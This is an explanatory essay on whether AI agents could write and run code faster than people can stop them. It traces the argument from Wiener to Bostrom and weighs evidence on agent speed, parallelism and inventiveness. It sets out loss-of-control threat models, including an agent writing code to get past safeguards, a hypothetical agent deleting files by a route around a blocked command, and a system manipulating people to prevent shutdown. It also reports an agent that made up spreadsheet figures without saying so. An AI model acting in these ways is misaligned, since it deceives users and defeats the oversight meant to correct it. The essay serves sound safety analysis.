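# Whether advanced AI systems could write and run their own new algorithms faster than humans can respond

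## What exactly is being claimed, and where does the idea come from?

One argument that people could lose control of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is based on speed. An AI system that runs into an obstacle could work out what is wrong, then write and run new code to get past it, and by the time a person stepped in, nobody could undo the result. This could happen even if the system were not malicious or much cleverer than a good engineer, as long as it finished before anyone intervened.

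A harmless version of this is routine. Suppose someone asks an AI to merge two hundred spreadsheets, then goes to make coffee. The program the AI writes stops with an error at a file that puts the day before the month. The AI reads the error message, opens the file, adds a few lines to convert the dates and runs the program again. The person comes back to a finished table and never hears about the error. This does no harm because the original files are intact. But if the AI had made the dates match by overwriting the originals, with no backup, the person would have wanted to stop it and come back too late.

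### Terms

The AI in that example is an AI agent, which is an AI model connected to tools that let it take actions, such as running commands, as well as produce text. An algorithm is a step-by-step method for solving a kind of problem, and code is one way to write it down. Long division is an algorithm, and a programmer could write it as code in any of dozens of languages. The date fix was new code but hardly a new algorithm. The distinction matters because the claim sounds much more dramatic when it refers to "algorithms" instead of "code".

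Safeguards can limit how the agent's code affects the rest of the world. A sandbox is a closed computing environment meant to keep what runs inside it from affecting anything outside. An approval step requires the agent to get a person's consent before acting. An automatic stop halts a system when a preset condition is met, without waiting for a person. For example, a household fuse cuts the current before anyone notices a problem.

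### Two durations

At bottom the claim is a comparison. Action time is the time an AI needs to diagnose a problem, write code, test it and run it up to the point of no return, which is the moment after which stopping the AI no longer prevents the harm. Response time is the time people need to detect what is happening, understand it, decide what to do and stop it. So:

action time = diagnosing + writing + testing + running

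response time = detecting + understanding + deciding + stopping

The time the AI takes and the time humans take to respond are both measured in wall-clock time, which is the total time that passes, including waiting. An agent that thinks for four seconds and then waits eleven minutes for its tests to finish has used a little over eleven minutes. First attempts tend to fail, so an agent may diagnose, write and test several times, and its total includes every round.

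An AI can be fast because one copy of a model completes a chain of steps quickly (serial speed) or because many copies work at the same time (parallel scale). A thousand copies can try a thousand fixes at once, which helps a lot when nobody knows which fix will work. But the extra copies don't help when there is only one plausible fix and it takes an hour to test.

It would be natural to say that the AI gets there first whenever its action time is shorter than the response time. This isn't quite right, because the two clocks need not start together. The AI's clock starts when it begins work on the problem. The people's clock starts only at the first sign they notice: an alert, an odd bill, a customer on the phone. (Detecting, in the sum above, is the time they then need to realise that the sign means trouble.) Call the gap between the two starts the unnoticed interval. The AI reaches the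 point of no return before the response is complete if

action time < unnoticed interval + response time

In an invented example, an agent needs 20 minutes to reach the point of no return, and the people on duty need 15 minutes to stop it completely after the first sign of trouble. Although their response takes five minutes less, they stop the agent in time only if that sign appears within the first five minutes. If it appears at minute 10, they finish at minute 25, which is five minutes too late. If it appears at minute 21, even an instant response would be too late.

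The ratio of machine speed to human speed therefore only partly determines whether people can respond in time. A fast agent can still leave them enough time if its last step is a bank transfer that takes days to clear, and a slow agent can finish before anyone responds if nobody is watching it. Safeguards also affect the timing. An approval step delays the action and alerts people before anything has happened. An automatic stop works without waiting for people to understand the problem and decide what to do.

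### Where the argument comes from

The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who named the field of cybernetics, compared the speed of machines with the speed of human response in a Chicago lecture in December 1959. *Science* printed the lecture the following May as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). Wiener disputed the view that people can always interfere and change course because nothing comes out of a machine that they have not put into it. He granted that we may sooner or later be able to understand any machine we build, but argued that our criticism of what it does "may be ineffective until long after it is relevant". His example is a driver whose car has already hit a wall by the time they see the danger and react.

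The car example is about slow reflexes, or a long response time in the terms used above. Wiener's other point is about missing information, which leads to a long unnoticed interval. This point fits AI agents rather better, since most of them do have an off switch. Human action, he wrote, is "a feedback action": we do something, see what happens and correct ourselves. A patient with locomotor ataxia may have nothing wrong with his muscles and still be unable to stand, because he can't sense what position his body is in. In the same way, people with a working switch "may not know, until too late, when to turn it off".

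None of this has to happen in seconds. In one of Wiener's examples, the owner of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output goes bankrupt making unsalable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener had less hard evidence than examples, and it came mostly from checkers programs. After 10 to 20 hours of play and practice, these could beat the person who had programmed them, using tactics that nobody had foreseen. They adjusted the weights in a fixed formula and wrote no new code. Instead of recommending that people react faster, Wiener thought we had better be quite sure that the purpose we put into a machine is the one we really want if its action is "so fast and irrevocable" that we cannot interfere once it has started.

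Machines that build other machines, which are absent from Wiener's article, appear in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) by the statistician I. J. Good. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, and Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. The first ultraintelligent machine, he wrote, would be the last invention people ever needed to make, so long as it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He found it curious that hardly anyone outside science fiction made this point.

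Good's argument in this passage, though, does not depend on how long the explosion takes or whether anyone could interrupt it. He discusses speed elsewhere, as a property of hardware. He expected computers' pulse rates to reach perhaps a million times the brain's, but still thought an ultraintelligent machine would probably have to be "ultraparallel", so he was counting on parallel scale as well as serial speed.

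Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has argued since the early 2000s that advanced AI could be catastrophic, compared the possible speed of machine minds with that of human brains in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008). The fastest neurons fire about a thousand times a second, and nerve signals travel at 150 metres a second at most. He argued that no law of physics forbids a brain that runs a million times faster. Such a mind would get through a year of thinking in 31 seconds and a millennium in eight and a half hours. It could at first act only as fast as the hands or machines it had to work with, but Yudkowsky argued that it would put its ingenuity into building faster ones, as a human civilisation would if it were locked in a box and could touch the outside world only through very slow mechanical arms.

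He then sketched a route by which an AI might do the same, starting from the ability to design proteins and ending with molecular machinery. The route would take about a week of outside time, or some 19,500 years for a mind running a million times faster than ours. After that, events would run on the AI's timescale. Yudkowsky wrote that "you have already lost" by the time you finish thinking "I should do something".

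He presented the route as something he had imagined, not as a forecast. The figure of a million is likewise a claim about what physics permits, not an estimate for any machine. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* criticizes a popular version of the comparison, which sets the firing rate of synapses (1 to 100 times a second) against the clock speed of a graphics chip (about a billion ticks a second). Clock speed doesn't measure how fast an AI thinks. On the A100, a chip that many AI developers have used, even reading from the memory cache closest to the processor takes about 30 ticks. Sandberg (2018), writing about faster computation in general, takes an intermediate position. He lists "gaps between oversight and system speed" among its risks and the slowness of large physical machinery among its limits.

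Yudkowsky's chapter also retells the first nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team produced in Chicago in 1942. The physicists took years to achieve the reaction, which then ran at the speed of nuclear interactions. Yudkowsky concludes that we can infer little from the pace of AI research about the pace of an AI once it exists. That's a fair point, but the story also helps the other side, because at 11:30 on the morning of the experiment a radiation detector tripped an emergency control rod, which shut the pile down without anyone having to decide anything.

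The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument its best-known form in *Superintelligence* (2014), which describes a "takeoff" from a machine of roughly human intelligence to one far beyond it. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries and leaves people time to adapt. A moderate one, as Grace (2014) summarised it in *Superintelligence 6*, lasts months or years. A fast one lasts minutes, hours or days, and then "Nobody need even notice anything unusual before the game is already lost." In that case, the first sign comes too late to respond, so only precautions already in place can help.

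Much of the dispute since then has been over whether takeoff would be fast, and little over what would follow if it were. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2*, for example, accepts that a takeoff of hours or days would leave existing institutions effectively no time to intervene, but disputes that takeoff would be that fast. In *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review of Bostrom's book, Brundage (2015) judged that Bostrom had shown a rapid takeoff to be worth serious attention without settling whether to expect one. Brundage cited the economist Robin Hanson, who holds that intelligence is a name for being good at many separate mental tasks, so there is no single place to improve it and no obvious way for one project to get far ahead of everyone else. Hanson had argued the point at length with Yudkowsky in 2008, in an exchange collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

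A fast takeoff requires both that greater intelligence makes a large difference and that the whole process is short. A more recent reply, *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026), argues that these two requirements are in tension. When the remaining problems are easy, even an agent that acts at random soon finds something useful, and in the paper's model superior intelligence speeds things up by a factor of only 1.8. When there are many possible answers and the evidence is noisy, intelligence matters much more, but the answers still have to be tested, which takes time in the physical world. The paper acknowledges an exception for digital work where the search is large and the tests are quick, though even there the advantage is limited by how much better the stronger agent is at predicting what will work. This exception covers an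 agent debugging software, which is the strongest case for the claim about code, so the paper's objection is weakest there.

Many readers will associate the idea of AI that writes and runs its own code with Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks. In CBS News' *Geoffrey Hinton on the promise, risks of advanced AI* (2023), Scott Pelley asked him about systems that autonomously write and execute their own computer code. Hinton called this a serious worry, and added that systems might escape control "by writing their own computer code to modify themselves". The mention of executing code came from Pelley, and Hinton's answer was about self-modification, which is narrower than writing code to get past any obstacle. He didn't mention speed. When Pelley asked why people couldn't just turn a malevolent system off, Hinton replied that it would be very good at manipulating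 them. Manipulation could still slow the human response, since people will take longer to shut a system down if it is talking them out of it.

### Three versions

These writers had different events in mind, and it helps to separate three versions of the claim.

In the shortest version, an agent commits a single harmful act within seconds, such as deleting a database, sending a payment or publishing a confidential file. As in Wiener's example of the car, the harm is done before anyone can react, so responding a minute sooner wouldn't help. The extent of the harm depends on what the agent could access and whether there is a backup. This version also requires the least capability from the AI, because deleting a database takes one line of familiar code.

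The second is a campaign lasting hours or days, in which the agent meets one obstacle after another and writes code to get past each. Break-ins to computer networks follow this pattern, and the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, is a recent case to compare with the theory. Either side could win here, because each round gives the agent another chance to leave a trace, and people who notice early have time to act. How long the agent goes unnoticed may therefore matter most. Inventiveness matters too, because the defenders may close the route the agent was using, and it would then have to find another.

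In the third version, AI systems improve AI systems over weeks or months, and each generation speeds up work on the next. This is slower than Bostrom's fast takeoff, and it can begin before anyone builds a machine of the kind Good described. The blog Planned Obsolescence describes a gradual form in which researchers hand over a little more of their work to each new generation of models, and progress speeds up long before any one system can do everything. The people who must respond are company boards, regulators and legislators, who can take years to decide, rather than engineers who can switch a system off. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that they would face other problems besides a takeover by AI, including new destructive technologies and a seizure of power by whoever controls the most capable systems.

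Evidence for one version of the claim gives little support to the others. For example, an agent wiping a disk in four seconds is no evidence that AI research will advance faster than governments can respond. Nor can we infer from a parliament's slowness that an engineer couldn't cut off an agent's access in time.

### What all three versions assume

All three do rest on the same five assumptions, though not with equal weight on each:

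1. The AI is fast in wall-clock time. It gets through the diagnosing, writing, testing and running quickly even with all the waiting counted in.
2. It is inventive enough. It can find a way past an obstacle it has not met before, including one that people put there to stop it.
3. It has permission to act, or can get by without it. It can run what it writes on systems that matter, and no sandbox or approval step holds it back.
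4. People respond slowly. They notice late, or need a long time to understand and decide, and no automatic stop does the job for them.
5. The harm is irreversible. Halting the AI afterwards does not bring back what was lost, and neither does anything else.

Inventiveness matters a great deal for the campaign but hardly at all for the single act. Deleting the only copy of a file is clearly irreversible, but it is much harder to say when self-improvement becomes irreversible, because the last week in which stopping would still help isn't obvious.

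The claim fails if any one of its five assumptions is false, and some of them are easy to make false. A backup or an approval step can do this without making any AI slower or less capable. But such a safeguard has to work for every agent every time, because if the harm is bad enough, the five assumptions need to hold together only once.

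## How fast do AI systems diagnose problems, write code and test it?

One assumption of the speed argument is that an AI diagnoses problems and writes, tests and runs code quickly in wall-clock time. Writing is the easiest of these steps to measure, and the one where AI's lead over people is most obvious. The speed of the other three depends on much besides the model.

### One token at a time

Nearly every AI agent runs on a language model, which reads and writes text as tokens. A token is a common word, a piece of a longer word or a punctuation mark, and in English it averages about three-quarters of a word. To write, the model uses all the text so far to calculate how likely each possible token is to come next. The software picks one and adds it to the text, and the model repeats the calculation. Each token has to be picked before the model can calculate the next one.

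A model writes tokens one after another. Each token takes a pass through the whole model, and much of that time goes on moving the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) from memory to the processor. If a model has to read 100 gigabytes of weights for every token, and its chips can move 5,000 gigabytes a second, it can't write more than 50 tokens a second, however fast the chips do arithmetic. Engineers can partly overcome this limit by spreading the model over more chips, or by having a small model guess several tokens ahead for the large one to check at once. But a single read of the weights can serve a hundred conversations at little extra cost, so it is usually much cheaper to run more copies than to make one copy faster.

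The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis reports in *Claude Fable 5.1* that this Anthropic model, released in September 2026, writes 62.2 output tokens a second. Claude Opus 5, another Anthropic model from 2026, writes 52.8 a second according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, or about 130 in its fast mode. In 2025, specialised chips from the American company Cerebras passed 2,000 tokens a second on some open-weight models, which anyone can download.

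A program of about 200 lines comes to something like 2,000 tokens, or as much text as 1,500 English words. With round figures for an adult's typing, speaking and silent reading, the comparison looks like this:

| | Words a minute | Time for 1,500 words |
|---|---|---|
| Person typing | 40 | 38 minutes |
| Person speaking | 150 | 10 minutes |
| Person reading | 240 | 6 minutes |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2,800 | 32 seconds |
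| Chip at 2,000 tokens a second | 90,000 | 1 second |

Fable 5.1 therefore writes about 70 times as fast as a person types. This is far below the factor of a million in Yudkowsky's thought experiment, and typing is only a small part of a programmer's work. The comparison with reading speed may matter more for anyone supervising an agent. The model writes nearly 12 times as fast as a person reads, so nobody can read along with even one agent working at full speed.

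Tokens per second is a loose guide to how quickly a model solves a problem. Artificial Analysis measures speed only while tokens are arriving, so its figures leave out the wait for the first token and any time an agent spends waiting for its tools. Models also differ greatly in how much they write. Most now produce reasoning before they answer, and *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) recorded the length of that reasoning for 18 models on simple questions that people typically solved in about a minute. Google's Gemini 4 Neon averaged 9,852 reasoning tokens per question and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 204, with almost the same accuracy. Companies count these tokens differently, so the ratio is rough. At 62 tokens a second, the longer reasoning would take more than two and a half minutes, which is slower than people typically were, and the shorter would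 take about three seconds.

AI systems can solve some fairly hard problems without writing out their reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* describes an experiment in which GPT-6 Astra had to answer this way. It roughly estimates that the model would solve half of the problems that take a person 15 to 40 minutes, with an uncertainty range of eight minutes to an hour.

### Ten thousand copies

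The clearest recent example of parallel scale comes from mathematics. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and for about 90 years nobody knew whether a smooth three-dimensional flow could break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. In September 2026 an OpenAI system proved that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how. The group of agents that found the proof had about 10,000 members working at the same time, and they got there 88 hours after the first agents started. Turning the proof into a form that a computer could check, and checking it, took another 17 hours. (The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI took up a method he and a colleague were already using, as Scientific American reported. OpenAI denies it.)

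None of the agents needed to be unusually fast. The Navier–Stokes effort used roughly 130 billion output tokens. If 10,000 agents had run for the full 88 hours, each would have written about 41 tokens a second, which is slower than Fable 5.1. The actual rate was probably somewhat higher, because OpenAI moved agents onto the problem partway through. A single agent writing at Fable 5.1's speed would need about 66 years to produce that many tokens.

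The 10,000 agents' four days of work can't be treated as 66 years of work, because much of what they wrote must have been dead ends or repeats of the same idea. Nobody ran the experiment with 100 agents to see how much longer it would take. The agents also had to send 2.7 million messages to keep each other informed. OpenAI's staff steered the work too, giving separate groups the versions of the problem that would lead to a proof or a disproof. When nearly 100 agents solved a related problem, on the Euler equations, in about 50 hours, staff moved agents over from other problems and gave them that solution to build on. Later, staff used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the best ideas from each group and share them among the groups.

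Extra copies of an AI system help more when the work can be divided among them. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, makes this distinction in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It doesn't count a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a 1,000-hour task, because they are easy to share out. Debugging a complicated system is harder to share out, because each fix reveals a new problem that only someone who knows what has already failed can understand.

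Suppose a bug has 1,000 possible fixes and each takes 12 minutes to test. One copy of an AI system needs 200 hours to test them all, while 1,000 copies need 12 minutes. Using 10,000 copies would still take 12 minutes, because more copies don't shorten each test. If the repair takes 50 fixes, each depending on the result of the last, the tests alone take ten hours with any number of copies.

Extra copies also help when success is unlikely but easy to recognise. If each attempt has a 5% chance of working, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 copies succeeds is 99.4%. This approach suits proofs, which a checking program can confirm. It also suits much of the code in the loss-of-control argument, because an agent can usually tell at once whether it has got past a barrier.

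However, OpenAI executives put the cost of solving the problem in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). That fits with public prices. Anthropic charges $50 per million output tokens for Fable 5.1, so 130 billion tokens would cost $6.5 million. An agent acting against its owners' wishes would have to find that much computing power and use it for days without anyone questioning the cost.

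### Agents and people on the same tasks

Output rates are a poor guide to how long a whole job takes. Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) timed people and agents on the same 16 tasks in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, including checking attendance data, predicting share prices and designing a company's web page. For each task, the researchers hired three freelancers with relevant experience, 48 in all, and let them use any software. Four agents attempted every task: ChatGPT Agent, Manus, and two versions of an open-source agent called OpenHands.

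On tasks that both the AI agents and the freelancers completed successfully, the agents took 88.3% less time, making them about 8.5 times as fast. They were faster mostly because they wrote programs, even for design work that people did with a mouse. But their success rates were 32.5 to 49.5% lower than the freelancers'. One agent that couldn't read some scanned bills made up plausible figures and put them in a spreadsheet without mentioning it.

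Leaving out failures was the right way to compare times, because attempts abandoned early take little time, but it also tilts the comparison towards tasks that suit agents. The models were from 2025, so the success rates are out of date. The time ratio may be too, though it's unclear in which direction, because a newer model might need fewer attempts or might write far more reasoning before each one.

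METR also reports that its agents are "typically several times faster than humans" on software tasks that they complete, largely because they take fewer actions. They often write a piece of code in one go where a person would build it up in stages, and they need to look up less. METR doesn't publish exact times because they vary so much with the company running the model and how the agent is set up.

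"Several times" and 8.5 times are both far below the factor of 70 for typing, because people spend only part of a job typing and agents spend much of theirs doing things other than writing.

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) describes a contest in which each participant had up to ten hours of active work to look for weaknesses in an organisation's live network. The researchers' agent, ARTEMIS, compared well with the professionals and cost a fraction as much. The sample was too small for firm statistical conclusions, and the contest measured how much participants found within a fixed time, not how quickly they found it. The network was also easier to attack than usual, because its IT staff knew about the test and manually approved flagged actions that would normally have been blocked. Against a real defence, the agent could have lost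 time finding another way in, or been caught.

Agents can quickly finish work that calls for judgment and still produce nothing usable. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, a research institute, and none met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee. This is a serious limit on AI as a replacement for staff, but less of a limit on the actions the speed argument is about, such as running a script to copy files, which either work or fail regardless of how well the script is written.

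### What a time horizon measures

The best-known figure in this area, METR's "time horizon", measures how long a task an AI model can complete, not how fast the model works. The length of a task is the time a human expert needs to do it. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of software tasks, including some from RE-Bench, its 2024 collection of AI research problems, and records how long they take. It then runs each AI agent six times on every task and fits a curve showing how the chance of success falls as the human time increases. The model's 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

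A two-hour time horizon means that the agent should succeed about half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours. The agent itself might need ten minutes or an hour. METR also says that the figure isn't how long an agent can work by itself.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) updated METR's measurements in November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The week is the time a person would need, not the time the agent takes, so people may have less than a week to notice what the agent is doing. If the agent were five times as fast as a human expert, it would finish a 40-hour task in eight hours and could do so overnight.

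Human time is also an uneven measure of how hard a task is for an AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks. The difficulty for AIs hardly rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The tasks are also tidier than most jobs. METR (2026) pointed out in January that everything in its suite was self-contained, whereas most work that takes people months requires collaboration. The November update added more open-ended tasks, and the models did worse on those that needed judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that when METR asked the models to design new tests for AI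 systems, its staff found none of the designs useful.

### Waiting

After an agent writes code, it usually faces a wait that a faster model wouldn't shorten, such as waiting for tests to finish, for its turn on a busy set of chips, or for a website that limits requests per minute.

Suppose an agent spends four hours of a ten-hour round of work thinking and writing, and the other six waiting. (This split is invented, and real ones vary a great deal from job to job.) If the thinking and writing become 100 times faster, they take 2.4 minutes instead of four hours. The waiting still takes six hours, so the agent is only about 1.7 times as fast overall.

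This is an instance of Amdahl's law, after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, who made the point in 1967 about machines with many processors. If a share *p* of the original time becomes *s* times faster and the rest stays the same, then:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

With *p* = 0.4 and *s* = 100, the overall speedup is 1 / (0.6 + 0.004), or 1.66. Infinitely fast thinking would raise it only to 1.67.

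People who expect bottlenecks to slow AI down rely heavily on this kind of calculation. The arithmetic is sound, but it is based on a fixed waiting time. Whether that time can shrink depends on what the agent is waiting for. If the six hours consist of 60 tests of six minutes each, 60 machines could run them all at once in six minutes. With the 2.4 minutes of thinking, the round would take 8.4 minutes, about 71 times as fast as before. If the six hours are one long experiment in which each stage needs the result of the last, more machines may not help at all.

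The three versions of the claim also involve different amounts of waiting. An agent deleting a database waits for almost nothing, since the command is only a few tokens long and nobody needs to test it first. An agent breaking into a network is limited by that network's speed and may have to wait for someone there to log in. AI research involves the most waiting, because testing an idea can require training a model, which takes a long time on many chips.

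METR's own testing is a small real-life example. A full evaluation of one model involves about 1,000 runs and in theory takes about a day. In practice it takes at least one to two weeks, because the equipment breaks and METR has to restart runs, and because several people check any run in which the agent may have cheated.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August its research staff were getting 3.1 working days of agent effort for every working day of human labour. OpenAI doesn't expect research as a whole to speed up as much as such figures suggest, because the steps that are hardest to automate will take up a growing share of its researchers' effort and computing power limits how many experiments they can run. On tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half of the agents' successes over the previous six months had involved at least one human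 intervention. An agent that has to wait for help is slowed to human speed. The person helping also sees what the agent is doing, which makes it less likely to work unnoticed for long.

According to Newsroom America, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that the overall pace of AI progress at Anthropic might have roughly doubled. That could happen if agents had become very fast at half of the work and no faster at the rest, or if they had improved modestly at all of it. Outsiders can't easily tell which, because before the assessment came out, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

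### Failed attempts

If a job has 20 steps and the agent has a 95% chance of getting each one right, its chance of getting all 20 right is about 36% (0.95²⁰).

Agents can retry after a mistake, but the time they lose depends on how soon they notice it. If each step takes ten minutes, a perfect run takes 3 hours and 20 minutes. If the agent notices every mistake as soon as it finishes the step, and can redo just that step, the job takes about 3 hours and 31 minutes on average. If the mistake shows up only at the end and the agent has to start over, the average is more than nine hours. Quick, clear error messages therefore save agents a lot of time, and programming provides more of them than most kinds of work.

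The 36% figure assumes that failures are independent, like rolls of a die. *Humanity's First Exam* shows that they often aren't. Its 544 questions come in 136 groups of four close variants, such as counting the mugs without steam in slightly different pictures. Kelly and colleagues gave each model every question six times and used the results to calculate its chance of getting 16 tries in a row right, four on each variant in a group. The best five models answered 96 to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, and their chance of getting all 16 right averaged 85.8%.

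A small difference in accuracy on one try can become a large one over many. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on a single try and by 29.4 points when all 16 tries had to succeed. With a single-try accuracy of 97.8%, Astra would have scored about 70% over 16 tries if its failures had been independent. It actually scored 92.4% because its mistakes were concentrated on a few questions that it kept getting wrong.

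This means that an agent doing a long job will complete more attempts without any error than the simple calculation suggests, but trying again after a failure may be useless. On average, about half of the shortfall in the 16-try scores came from questions that a model got wrong all six times. METR found something similar with OpenAI's older GPT-5 on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Repeating the same approach can help only with the mixed group, so the agent needs a new approach for the tasks it always fails.

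These exam results probably understate how reliable coding agents are. The researchers picked questions that earlier models had got wrong, 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images, and the models had no tools. An agent writing code works mainly with text and can run the code to check it.

Failures take up much of the time in real projects, too. In *BIABench* (2026), which tests agents on analyzing microscope images and similar data, runs that scored close to zero took a median of 21 minutes, against 10 minutes for runs that went reasonably well. Within any one task, however, longer runs scored about the same as shorter ones, so the most likely explanation is that hard tasks take longer and go wrong more often. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which human contributors needed roughly 16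 hours of work for each 1% improvement and spent most of that time on ideas that didn't work.

Useful work usually requires every step to go right, but an agent trying to get past a barrier can fail repeatedly if one success is enough. Today's models look much stronger by that standard. The five best models in *Humanity's First Exam* all scored 100% when at least one of 16 tries had to be right. The consequences of a failure would depend on where it happened. A script that crashes on the agent's own machine delays it by a few seconds, and probably nobody notices. But five wrong passwords on someone else's server can lock the account and send an alert, which lets people start responding.

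## Can AI systems devise new algorithms, or only write familiar code?

An agent that keeps failing with one approach needs a different one, and running faster won't produce one. The speed argument therefore assumes that AI systems can be inventive. Sceptics' longstanding claim that AI models only rearrange code they saw in training is harder to believe now than it was in 2023. But "new algorithms" vary widely in how novel they are, and much of the speed argument requires only modest novelty.

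### Four levels of novelty

1. Reuse. The agent applies a known method to the kind of problem it was made for. The date conversion in the spreadsheet example is reuse, since programmers have written the same few lines countless times.
2. Adaptation. The agent gets a known method to work in a new setting. In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher and Claude set a record for factoring large numbers by running an established method on graphics chips.
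3. Combination. The agent joins several known methods into one that does better than any of them alone. Python's built-in sorting method, which Tim Peters wrote in 2002, is a human example. It uses one old technique to put short stretches of a list in order and another to merge them.
4. Invention. The agent finds a method that nobody had. The clearest example is an algorithm for the logic problem 3-SAT, which AI systems found in October 2026.

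The line between devising a new method and applying a familiar one is not always clear. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that an OpenAI model disproved a mathematical conjecture with tools that mathematicians already had, though nobody seems to have applied them in that area. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI said the model "just executed like an amazing mathematician". Melanie Matchett Wood, a Harvard mathematician, thought people had probably made little progress because they believed the conjecture was true. Designers of a safeguard could similarly miss a way around it if they are so sure none exists that they never look.

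On this scale, a single harmful act needs only reuse, while a campaign against a computer network also needs some adaptation and perhaps an occasional invention. AI research gains most from invention, but much of it is engineering, where adaptation is enough.

Whether a method is new to the world matters far less to the people in charge of an agent than whether they expected it. Suppose a company blocks the command its agent would normally use to delete files. The agent, trying to clear some disk space, gets an error and writes three lines of Python that delete the files through a different function. Any programming student could have written that code, but the company still loses its files because whoever set up the block thought only of one command, not of other ways to delete files.

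### What adaptation did to a record

RSA, a widely used form of encryption, relies on the difficulty of finding the two prime numbers that were multiplied to make a very large number. In 1991 the company RSA published a list of such large numbers as a challenge. In 2020 a team factored one with 829 bits (binary digits), using thousands of computers over several months, as Hall recounts in *What’s the tech behind this new record-setting crypto crack?*. Nobody broke that record for six years.

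Two factoring records were then set 16 days apart in September 2026. Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, factored an 862-bit number at the start of the month, and *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives the two factors of an 896-bit number that Weis factored "with Claude" on September 19. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) attributes the records to Claude and idle graphics chips. The agents adapted existing open-source software to run on those chips. The mathematics was decades old, and *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a site that tracks such records, classes the results as "faster engineering, not a math break".

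The 16 days separate two announcements and don't measure how long either factorization took. Another Cognition engineer suggested that the 862-bit number may have taken Lu seven months. Early accounts disagreed about AI's part in that record. Hall reported that Lu had seemingly used no AI, while Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* credited AI agents and graphics chips. A person with relevant expertise chose RSA-896 as the target and had the machines to factor it.

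Even so, anyone who relied on the public record to judge which old keys were safe would have had little warning. Adaptation also has limits, because better use of graphics chips won't close the gap between the 896-bit number and the 2048-bit keys now in common use, which *Is RSA broken?* estimates are roughly 35 billion times harder to factor.

### Searching with a score

The best-understood way for AI to find new algorithms is a loop: propose a program, score it automatically, keep the best ones and repeat. Google DeepMind announced a system of this kind, AlphaEvolve, in May 2025. As Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) describe it in *AlphaEvolve*, a search goes like this:

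1. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a second program, the evaluator, that gives any version a score.
2. The system picks some earlier versions and puts them, with their scores, in front of a language model.
3. The model proposes an edit.
4. The evaluator runs the edited program and scores it.
5. The system stores the result, keeps promising versions as starting points, and goes back to step 2.

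The search keeps some mediocre programs along with the best one, because they may contain tricks that become useful later. If it kept only the best program, every version would soon resemble that one, and the search would get stuck on small variations of one idea.

The model can be wrong nearly all the time and still make progress. Say that only one proposal in 1,000 is an improvement, and that each improvement raises the score by 1%. After 100,000 proposals the system has found about 100 improvements, and together they multiply the score by 1.01¹⁰⁰, or about 2.7. (Real searches slow down as the easy gains run out.)

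AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices, or grids of numbers, that takes 48 multiplications and works for complex numbers. The textbook method takes 64, and a method that Volker Strassen published in 1969 takes 49. The engineering results were probably worth more to Google. A new rule for assigning jobs to machines recovered about 0.7% of the company's computing capacity, and a faster version of one calculation cut the training time of Gemini, Google's language model, by about 1%. On more than 50 open mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known answer in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%.

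Before AlphaEvolve, DeepMind's AlphaDev discovered sorting routines that are now in everyday software, according to Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* But AlphaEvolve can work on any problem for which someone can write an evaluator. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and Wagner (2025) tried it on 67 problems from several areas of mathematics. It rediscovered the best known answer in most cases and found a better one in several.

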